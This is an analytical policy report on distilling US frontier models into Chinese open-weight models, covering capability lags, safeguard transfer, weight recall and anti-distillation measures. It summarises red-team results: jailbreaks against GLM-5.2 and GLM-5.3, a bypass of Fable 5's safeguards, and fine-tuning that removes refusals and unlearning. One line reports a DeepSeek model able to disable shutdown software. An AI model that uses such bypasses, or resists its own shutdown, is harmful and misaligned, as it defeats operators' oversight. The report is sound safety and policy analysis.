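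Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She considers several other factors at least as important, including Chinese researchers' own inventions and the theft of trade secrets by other means. She also said that public information doesn't show how large the boost is.

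Her position fits the evidence best. Training on closed models' outputs probably saved these companies time and money, especially on agentic coding, but most of their models' abilities came from their own pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Sources also disagree about whether a student model can overtake its teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a company catch up, and that to get ahead it needs better algorithms or data of its own. But Interconnects points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

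### How far behind are open-weight models?

If distillation is very effective, open-weight models should follow closed ones closely. They do, but estimates of the lag range from two months to a year, partly because people measure it differently.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. To allow for noise, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and treated the open model as level if it won in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to open models, and requiring the open model to have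 the higher score increases the average lag to six months.

Raschka uses another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. At release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

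*How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, uses about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets target scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long after a closed model an open model reached each one. Mozilla fitted a lag to data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the ECI restricted to cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, also used the ECI and gives the highest estimate.

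| Source | Basis | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | ECI | 2025 | about 1 year |
| Mozilla | length of tasks | 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
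| Barry | cybersecurity ECI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The safety report's one-year lag is hard to reconcile with Epoch's three months, since both figures come from the same index. The report's caption doesn't include the method used to measure the lag, so Epoch's figure deserves more weight.

These lags reflect everything that open developers do, so they don't show how much distillation contributes. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a chart by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, puts Chinese models about 26 ECI points behind American ones in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 behind that November. Although SCSP is very concerned about distillation, it cautions that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese engineers with real advances.

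The timing doesn't support the view that distillation explains most of the progress. Chinese models did most of their catching up before R1's release in January 2025. The gap widened during 2025, when, according to the joint advisory, Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. But it might have widened more without distillation. Distillation may also have contributed to the earlier catching up, since ChatGPT's answers had been available to train on since 2023.

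### Why benchmarks may flatter open models

Open-weight models lag nearly twice as far behind closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, as on public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that their developers may leave some benchmark questions in the training data, or may tune their models to do well on known tests. Distillation makes such tuning easy, because whoever collects a teacher's answers also chooses the questions and can pick ones that resemble a public benchmark. Narrow copying of this kind worked best in the Berkeley study of 2023.

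Tests on real work give similar results. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

The private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap somewhat. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software can make a model perform slightly worse. *How far behind are open models* also notes that OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. But every public comparison leaves out models that closed developers haven't released, so the lag behind the best existing models is probably longer.

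A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models built by unauthorised distillation don't match the original's full performance, but appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and cited the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. The results of its successor, GLM-5.3, only partly support his argument. By October, GLM-5.3 had passed the closed model GPT-5.4 (from March) on Epoch's cybersecurity index, but was still slightly behind GPT-5.5 (from April).

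Uneven scores aren't good evidence of distillation either. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science than on abstract puzzles. This may be because programming is easier to distil, or because Chinese companies have put more effort into the skills that customers pay for.

### What would settle it?

The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without closed models' outputs. Outsiders can't do this for a leading Chinese model, according to CNAS, because they would need the developer's base model, its private training data and the text harvested from closed models, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developers could run smaller versions of the test, and may already know roughly how much Claude's answers improve their models, but they have little reason to publish the result.

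Researchers can run such tests on small models. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before any fine-tuning. Training on questions and bare answers raised this to 3.4%, while training on reasoning from small or mid-sized GPT, Claude and Gemini models raised it to between 52% and 55%. On a harder set called MATH, training on bare answers raised the score from 1.0% to 11.3%, and training on the closed models' reasoning raised it only a little more, to between 12% and 16%.

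Even on the easier problems, this doesn't show that the reasoning had to come from a closed model. A company that lost access to Claude would use reasoning traces from R1, Kimi or its own models rather than bare answers, and those traces might work nearly as well. In the OpenThoughts experiments, the open-weight QwQ was a better teacher than the stronger R1.

A more useful experiment would train three copies of one strong base model: one on a closed model's text, one on an open-weight model's text, and one on its own filtered answers. All three would then go through the same reinforcement learning. If the first copy started ahead but lost its lead during reinforcement learning, the closed model's text would have saved some training time but added little lasting ability.

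If harvesting has fallen sharply, as Anthropic's early evidence suggests, changes in the lag could show how much Chinese developers depended on Claude. If they depended on it heavily, their next few models should fall further behind, especially in coding and tool use, which they harvested most. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag isn't yet evidence against heavy dependence, since Moonshot could have trained it on answers it collected between May and July.

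A steady lag might mean only that companies had switched to other closed models or were using saved answers, and a growing lag might come from a shortage of chips. Comparing developers would help separate these causes. If the heaviest users of Claude fell behind Chinese rivals that had similar chips but had used Claude less, the loss of Claude's answers would be the more likely explanation.

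## Do safeguards pass to the student?

A student trained on a closed model's answers acquires that model's abilities much more reliably than its safeguards. The closed model's developer applies filters, monitoring and account bans on its own servers, so these don't pass to the student. The student can learn to refuse dangerous requests as its teacher does, but only if its training data includes refusals, and the people who collect that data have little reason to keep them. A distilled open model's safeguards therefore depend mostly on its own developer.

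### What text can carry

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safeguards that developers train into a model from those they add when they turn it into a product. If someone asks a closed model for help writing malware, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. A separate program called a classifier may also block the request before the model answers. If the same customer keeps trying, a monitoring system may alert the developer's staff, who can close the account.

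Of a closed model's refusals, classifier and account monitoring, only the refusals are text that the model wrote, so only they can end up in a student's training data. The classifier has its own weights, which never leave the server, and the model's answers contain nothing about how the developer monitors accounts. When the classifier blocks a request, the collected dataset has no answer to it.

Whether the student trains on refusals depends on which questions the collector asks and which answers it keeps. Suppose a company collects 100,000 answers to programming questions, and 200 of them are refusals. Refusals contain nothing useful about programming, so the company would probably delete them with a simple script, and the student would then train on none.

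Distillation can also weaken safeguards that the student already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, which is training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The protection quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on unrelated Wikipedia text. Earlier studies that they cite found that harmless fine-tuning can undo other safeguards too. A model that refuses dangerous requests may therefore refuse fewer of them after a developer fine-tunes it on thousands of Claude's harmless answers.

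### Is Anthropic right?

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of American ones. This is certainly true of filters, monitoring and bans, but it would also be true of a model distilled with permission. Anthropic gave no test results for refusals. The claim is still plausible for refusals because, by Anthropic's account, the companies mostly collected answers about coding, tool use and agent work, and Claude seldom has reason to refuse such requests.

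The 2023 imitation experiments are some evidence that safeguards can pass to the student, since the Berkeley team's models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers. Most of those answers came from conversations that users had posted, which covered many subjects and probably included some refusals. But toxicity tests measure insults and hateful language, and a polite model can still explain how to break into a computer. The result makes it likely that a student would learn refusals if its training data contained them, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's imitators refused dangerous requests.

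Anthropic's report also says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude's text to make its models more restrictive, at least about politics. A company could use the same method to teach a model to refuse requests for malware.

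### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests leading models for the government. In 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones on both security and performance. Its most detailed recent test of safeguards, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), compares GLM-5.2, a Zhipu model released in June 2026, with other models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

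The testers wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. They sent each request alone, then with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. For each model, they used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most requests either way, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit development tasks, in which it had to build working attacks from flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. The tasks didn't mention a malicious purpose, and the model never refused, even though each task could run to 300 messages. Its refusals apparently depended more on how a user described the work than on the work itself.

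On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their outside filters on and ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any. These conditions match what a user of each model would face, but they make the comparison an unfair test of refusal training. It doesn't show how often Claude would refuse with its filters off, so it can't show how much of Claude's refusal training a student had failed to learn.

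CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then tested Kimi K3 together, using all 41 of the Chrome flaws and a simulated company network with about 20 machines (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Breaking into the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome flaws, overall score | 32% | 24% | – |
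| Chrome flaws, attacks that gained full control | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Network attack, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and its builders had deliberately left a way in, so this is evidence of little more than K3's ability to attack small, weakly defended systems. The testers had switched off the American models' outside safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the table compares abilities rather than safeguards. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network.

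In September, Anthropic published its own test of Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and chose the techniques, but the result is consistent with CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2.

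### Distillation or the developers' own choices?

These tests show that several Chinese models have weak safeguards, but the developers' own choices explain this better than distillation does. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused more biology questions than DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi models did, although the joint advisory accuses all three companies of distilling American models. If distillation determined a model's safeguards, theirs should be about equally weak.

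Safeguards also change between versions from the same company. A Chinese AI-safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). DeepSeek evidently could strengthen its safeguards when it worked on them, though the model could still disable software meant to shut it down.

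A developer can add refusal training after distillation. For example, a company that trains a model on Claude's coding answers can then fine-tune it on refusals the company has written. Distillation might still contribute indirectly to weak safeguards if it helps a company build a dangerously capable model before the company has done much work on safety.

Some weak safeguards may also be deliberate. Security staff develop exploits to test their own software, and a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them. Bengio and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which commercially valuable coding skills can also help attackers. The developer of a closed model can give trusted customers more freedom, but the publisher of an open-weight model has to choose one set of refusals for everyone.

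Even good refusals offer limited protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can modify them to remove refusals. For this reason, CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse these models. Researchers have also developed "unlearning" methods to suppress a model's dangerous knowledge after pretraining, but Bengio and colleagues report that others have reversed these methods by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

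### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the weights still contain the dangerous knowledge. Developers can instead filter that material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Every copy of the weights then keeps this safeguard, because the knowledge isn't there.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with small models that they pretrained from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They chose biology that might be relevant to weapons, and measured it with harmless stand-in questions from a public benchmark called WMDP-Bio. Their filter worked in two stages:

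1. A program searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. It passed about 91% of the documents without further checks.
2. A small classifier read the documents that contained at least two of the terms, and rejected those that seemed to contain the unwanted knowledge.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model. The researchers tried a stricter version, which removed every document flagged by the word list, and a milder one, which used the classifier only on the data for the last phase of training.

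The original benchmark didn't reliably measure knowledge, because picking the longest of the four options gave the right answer 46% of the time. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model rated each possible answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

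The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the same collection of scientific papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. The filtered models still resisted substantially. By the researchers' measure, filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, didn't restore the missing knowledge. Filtering should therefore survive fine-tuning on a teacher's harmless answers much better than refusals do.

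That doesn't make the protection permanent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much, because someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Distillation datasets can also be much larger than theirs. DeepSeek's R1 fine-tuning used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens, about 21 times as many, though few of DeepSeek's tokens would have concerned dangerous biology. The researchers expect good data to be an attacker's main obstacle, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. A closed model that answered dangerous questions freely could supply such data much more cheaply, so refusals and filters on closed models also help protect filtered open ones.

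Filtering also didn't stop the models from using dangerous information that someone gave them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models did well when each question came with the right summary. Adding circuit breaking fixed this, but combining the summaries with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. An attacker who already has the right document may not gain much from a model that can read it, but an agent that searches the web could find documents for itself.

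Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning any better than models trained on unfiltered data. They argue that filtering can remove a fact about a virus because it appears in only a few documents, but a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge.

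All of these results come from small models that answered multiple-choice questions and had no training as assistants. The models were also weaker than other open models of their size. The results are reasonable evidence that filtering can remove specific scientific facts, but much weaker evidence about skills that a large model could work out from related material.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried a form of filtering on a leading model, aimed at a skill instead of a set of facts. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. During development, Moonshot noticed it getting steadily better at hacking, although nobody had set out to teach it. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the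 ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system's core. The model got the software's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to produce an attack that could run any code it liked. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

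| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3, because the cuts prevented only about a sixth of what would have been a 57-point improvement. At first people could use the model only through Moonshot's apps and API, but the company published the weights on 4 November, so anyone can now download it.

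At least two things probably explain why filtering did so much less here than in the biology experiment. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on a model that had already finished pretraining, so whatever K3 had learned about security was still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the start.

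Moonshot's aim was also more modest than making the model harmless. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company wants to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It considers K3.1 Pro acceptable because the best closed models are still ahead, and argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software. Its experiment is still a clear example of a developer choosing how dangerous an open model should be, whatever it had learned from Claude.

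### What refusals can't hold back

Refusals might keep dangerous abilities out of a student's training data even if the student doesn't learn to refuse. If Claude never writes an exploit, nobody can train on its exploits. This could be one reason K3 did worse at exploits than the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain that gap. But the gap needn't last, since K3.1 Pro came out about three months after K3 and solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's hacking tasks, even with the security material removed from its further training.

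A student can also become more capable of harmful tasks by training only on answers that its teacher's safeguards allowed. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training an open model on harmless-looking outputs from a safeguarded closed model could close about 40% of the gap in harmful abilities between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

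Refusals alone therefore don't confine an ability to the closed model. They still make misuse harder, because they deny people both direct help and the most direct training data. But a developer that wants to keep a dangerous ability from spreading also has to consider who is collecting its model's harmless answers in bulk.

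## Can released weights be recalled?

When someone finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can fix the safeguards on its own servers or switch the model off. Nobody can do that to an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Stopping a closed model's abilities from spreading would require cutting off access to it and recalling both the datasets of its answers and the weights of models trained on those answers. A developer can cut off access within hours, but the datasets and weights are on other people's machines, and the most anyone can do is make them harder to find or run.

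### Switching off Fable 5

A developer can withdraw a closed model quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered it on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

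The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to watch for and fix security problems, report malicious use to the government, and contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

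The shutdown stopped people from asking Fable 5 anything new, but they kept the answers they had already saved. A company that had collected answers during the first three days could have trained on them throughout the shutdown. It could also have kept collecting answers from Anthropic's other models, which the order didn't cover.

Other models could also do what had alarmed the government, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reports that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, from a family whose weights Moonshot publishes. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that Fable 5 had done nothing special. But if Anthropic was right, the government had withdrawn the one model it could, while a similar ability remained available for download.

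Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Every user got the filter at once, because Fable 5 runs only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it.

### What became of the ShareGPT conversations

ShareGPT, the website that supplied Vicuna's training data, closed its interface for downloading conversations in bulk in the spring of 2023, but several people already had copies. A Hugging Face user called RyokoAI posted about 90,000 conversations collected before the closure. Another user started with about 100,000 and cut them to around 53,000, partly by deleting conversations in which ChatGPT moralised or declined to help. Engineers now use a version of that file as sample traffic when measuring how fast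 a server can run a language model.

Closing the interface therefore prevented new bulk downloads but did not recall data that had already been downloaded. Hugging Face could delete the copies on its own site, but OpenAI would have had trouble demanding this on copyright grounds, since its terms give users ownership of their outputs. An unpublished harvested dataset is even harder to recall, because outsiders may not know it exists.

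Deleting every copy of a dataset would not change the models already trained on it. Training changes a model's weights, and the finished model no longer needs the text it trained on. Vicuna would answer questions the same way if every ShareGPT conversation disappeared. Deleting a dataset helps only if it prevents someone from training on it in the future.

### WizardLM-2

In April 2024, Microsoft tried to take back the published weights of WizardLM-2, which its researchers in Asia had built by fine-tuning Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral-8x22B. In a post they later deleted, the researchers said they had trained it mostly on text written by AI. Models rewrote instructions to make them harder and improved one another's answers. In a step the team called co-teaching, earlier WizardLM models held simulated chats with other leading models, some of them proprietary, and the models judged one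 another's work. WizardLM-2 was therefore probably trained partly on the outputs of closed models.

The team announced the model on Monday 15 April and removed it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to an employee in a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The board tests whether a model will do harmful things, such as create violent or disturbing content. The next day, in an X post quoted by Android Authority, the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing and said it was completing the test quickly.

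Microsoft removed WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face after a few hours, but 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to both sites. The model's largest version has 141 billion parameters, which take up about 280 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Downloading it over a one-gigabit connection takes less than 40 minutes.

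OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had also begun offering WizardLM-2 before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model available under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and published its own toxicity test results. Microsoft had little legal basis to object, because it had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants permission irrevocably.

The WizardLM-2 case is good evidence that deleting a well-publicised model after a few hours doesn't remove it from circulation. It's weaker evidence about what a serious effort could achieve, since there is no sign that Microsoft pursued the copies. Nobody showed that the model was dangerous, either. If it had been helping people make weapons, hosting sites and governments would probably have worked much harder to suppress it. An obscure model might also disappear if its developer deleted it early enough, though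 nobody could confirm that no copies were left.

### One release, many descendants

People also modify the models they download, so a recall would have to find those versions as well as the copies. An article reposted on longform.social cites a count of more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. That count covers the whole Qwen family and probably includes many models that hardly anyone uses, but it gives some idea of how many files could be involved.

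A single release can quickly lead to many derivatives. Suppose ten people fine-tune a new model, and each publishes the result along with copies compressed to four different sizes. That makes 50 derivatives. Someone else could then merge pairs of the ten tuned models, for instance by averaging their weights. There are 45 possible pairs, and each merged model can be compressed or tuned again.

Hosting sites can easily find exact copies of a file, because identical files have the same fingerprint, a short code calculated from their contents. Fine-tuning, merging and compression all change the fingerprint. To remove these derivatives as well, a site would have to rely on their publishers' descriptions or compare the weights. Comparing weights can often reveal which model another was made from, because light fine-tuning changes most of the numbers only slightly, but it requires access to the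 file.

Outsiders usually don't have that access when a company puts a derivative inside a product. In March 2026, Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its Cursor programming tool, without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed the requests. One request contained a model name that included "kimi-k2p5". Anysphere could have hidden the connection by choosing another name.

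### Chinese models in American products

Composer 2 was one of the cases in a report published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026). They investigated three American companies and found Chinese open-weight models in all of them:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One is behind an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
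- DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.
- Anysphere built its flagship model on Kimi K2.5.

The chairs chose these three companies as illustrations, so the cases can't show what share of American firms use Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a broader figure from the report, that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the previous year. But a download may come from any country, and may lead to a product or only a brief experiment. Spending is also a poor measure of use, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing because the weights were free.

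The chairs warn that removing these models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars (also reported in Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They base this on the US experience with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it, and Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

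The companies' own evidence suggests that models can be replaced much more quickly. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. The chairs themselves write that replacing derivatives can take months. A rural carrier has to send someone up a mast to replace its equipment, but a company that uses a model through a standard interface can often change a setting and rerun its tests.

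Removal across the economy could still take years, mainly because nobody has a list of where the models are. A hospital that buys scheduling software may not know that it contains a tuned Qwen model, and the vendor may have bought that part from someone else. The chairs want an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models in each product and where they came from, which would shorten the search considerably. They also found that American developers offered no open-weight model with comparable price and performance, so some companies would have no equally good replacement.

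Even removing the models from every American product wouldn't recall the weights. Companies that obey the law would stop running them, but the files would remain available to everyone else.

The permanence of released weights also protects those companies from the models' developers. The chairs report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A business with a copy on its own servers can keep running the model whatever happens to later versions, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access to it the same day.

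### Who is held back?

Released weights can't be recalled, but removing a model from Hugging Face, where most people get open models, would make it harder to use. Links would break, programs that download the model automatically would stop working, and casual users would probably choose another model. Someone who badly wanted that model would only need to find one surviving copy.

Hardware is a more serious obstacle for the largest models. The table gives the memory needed for the weights alone, compressed to four bits per parameter. Running the model takes somewhat more.

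| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 2 GB | an ordinary laptop |
| WizardLM-2 | 141 billion | about 70 GB | one or two data-centre chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | at least 18 chips with 80 GB each |

Few individuals own enough chips to run Kimi K3, but they can rent them. Three servers with eight chips each would cost roughly $70 an hour at 2025 prices, which would put off a curious teenager but not a criminal group that expects to make millions from ransom payments. Distillation also weakens the hardware limit, because a smaller student model may have enough of the ability an attacker wants.

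Most people need rented machines to run large models, so hosting companies can still limit how the models are used. A company that runs Kimi K3 and sells access to it can read customers' requests, add filters and close accounts, much as Anthropic can with Claude. A company that only rents out the machines knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but usually not what they are running. Either kind of company can turn away suspicious customers, but those customers can then try a less careful company or one in another country. Attackers with their own chips, including some governments, don't need a host.

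Laws can add some pressure to delete released weights. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) mentions a British bill creating an offence for AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. A law like that gives hosting sites a strong reason to delete such models. It also lets the police act when they find a copy, but doesn't help them find copies that people keep privately.

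Recalling an old model also matters less over time, mainly because people can download a more capable one. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than K3, so an attacker with enough hardware has little reason to prefer K3. But K3 can still do everything it could do in July. Software updates will fix some of the vulnerabilities it could find, though many organisations install them late, and information about a virus doesn't go out of date in the same way.

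Only two of these limits, hardware costs and hosting companies' caution, are likely to hinder a determined attacker, and a well-funded one can get around both. The House chairs cite public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026 using an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could have closed the attacker's account if the attacker was using its API, but it could have done nothing if the attacker was running a downloaded copy.

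### The last chance to change course

Williams and colleagues consider who should be responsible when people modify a model and make it more dangerous. They point out that a growing number of people around the world modify models, so regulating all of them directly would be difficult and could hold back useful work. They expect that governments will need to require the original developers to reduce the risks from later modifications. For open-weight models, the developer has to do most of that work before publishing the weights.

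A developer can at least delay publishing the weights, which is irreversible. Moonshot kept Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers for twelve days before releasing them. If outside testers had found a serious danger in that time, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model as quickly as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Twelve days is a short time to test a leading model, but it is much longer than Microsoft had with WizardLM-2.

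## Can closed models' outputs be kept out of training?

A company that sells a model's answers can't fully control what buyers do with them. It can make the answers harder to collect in bulk and less useful for training. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its newest measures had cut harvesting by 90% or more. Most such measures also make the model a little worse or less convenient for honest customers. The law offers limited protection, because terms of use bind only the people who agree to them and a model's answers probably have no copyright.

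### Hiding the reasoning

Distillers want reasoning traces most, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show users only summaries of them. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic has tested how much this helps. A student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%.

How well the summaries protect a model depends on the student's score before training. If the student started at 70%, the summaries removed most of the benefit, but if it started at 40%, they removed only about a fifth. Hiding the reasoning also leaves the rest of the output exposed. *The Distillation Game* points out that the problem is broader than reasoning traces. One developer improved a Qwen model's coding by training it on a frontier model's actions alone.

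Leaving steps out of a model's answers to hinder distillation also hurts users who need those steps. A mathematician needs every step of a proof to check it, and Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that omitting steps would hurt the mathematician as much as a distiller.

Claude's API sends customers the reasoning in encrypted form. The customer's program returns it with each new message so that Claude has the full context. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a newer check that makes the API return an error if the customer has changed the earlier part of the conversation that produced the reasoning. The check covers accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four recent models, and every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

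Honest developers change earlier messages too. A program that works on one task for hours may condense its old messages to save space, and its developer now has to rewrite the code that does this or switch to Anthropic's own tool for it. The developer can instead let the API drop the old reasoning, but Claude may then write much more text, which the customer pays for. People who use Claude only through Anthropic's apps don't have to do anything.

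### Checking customers and watching for patterns

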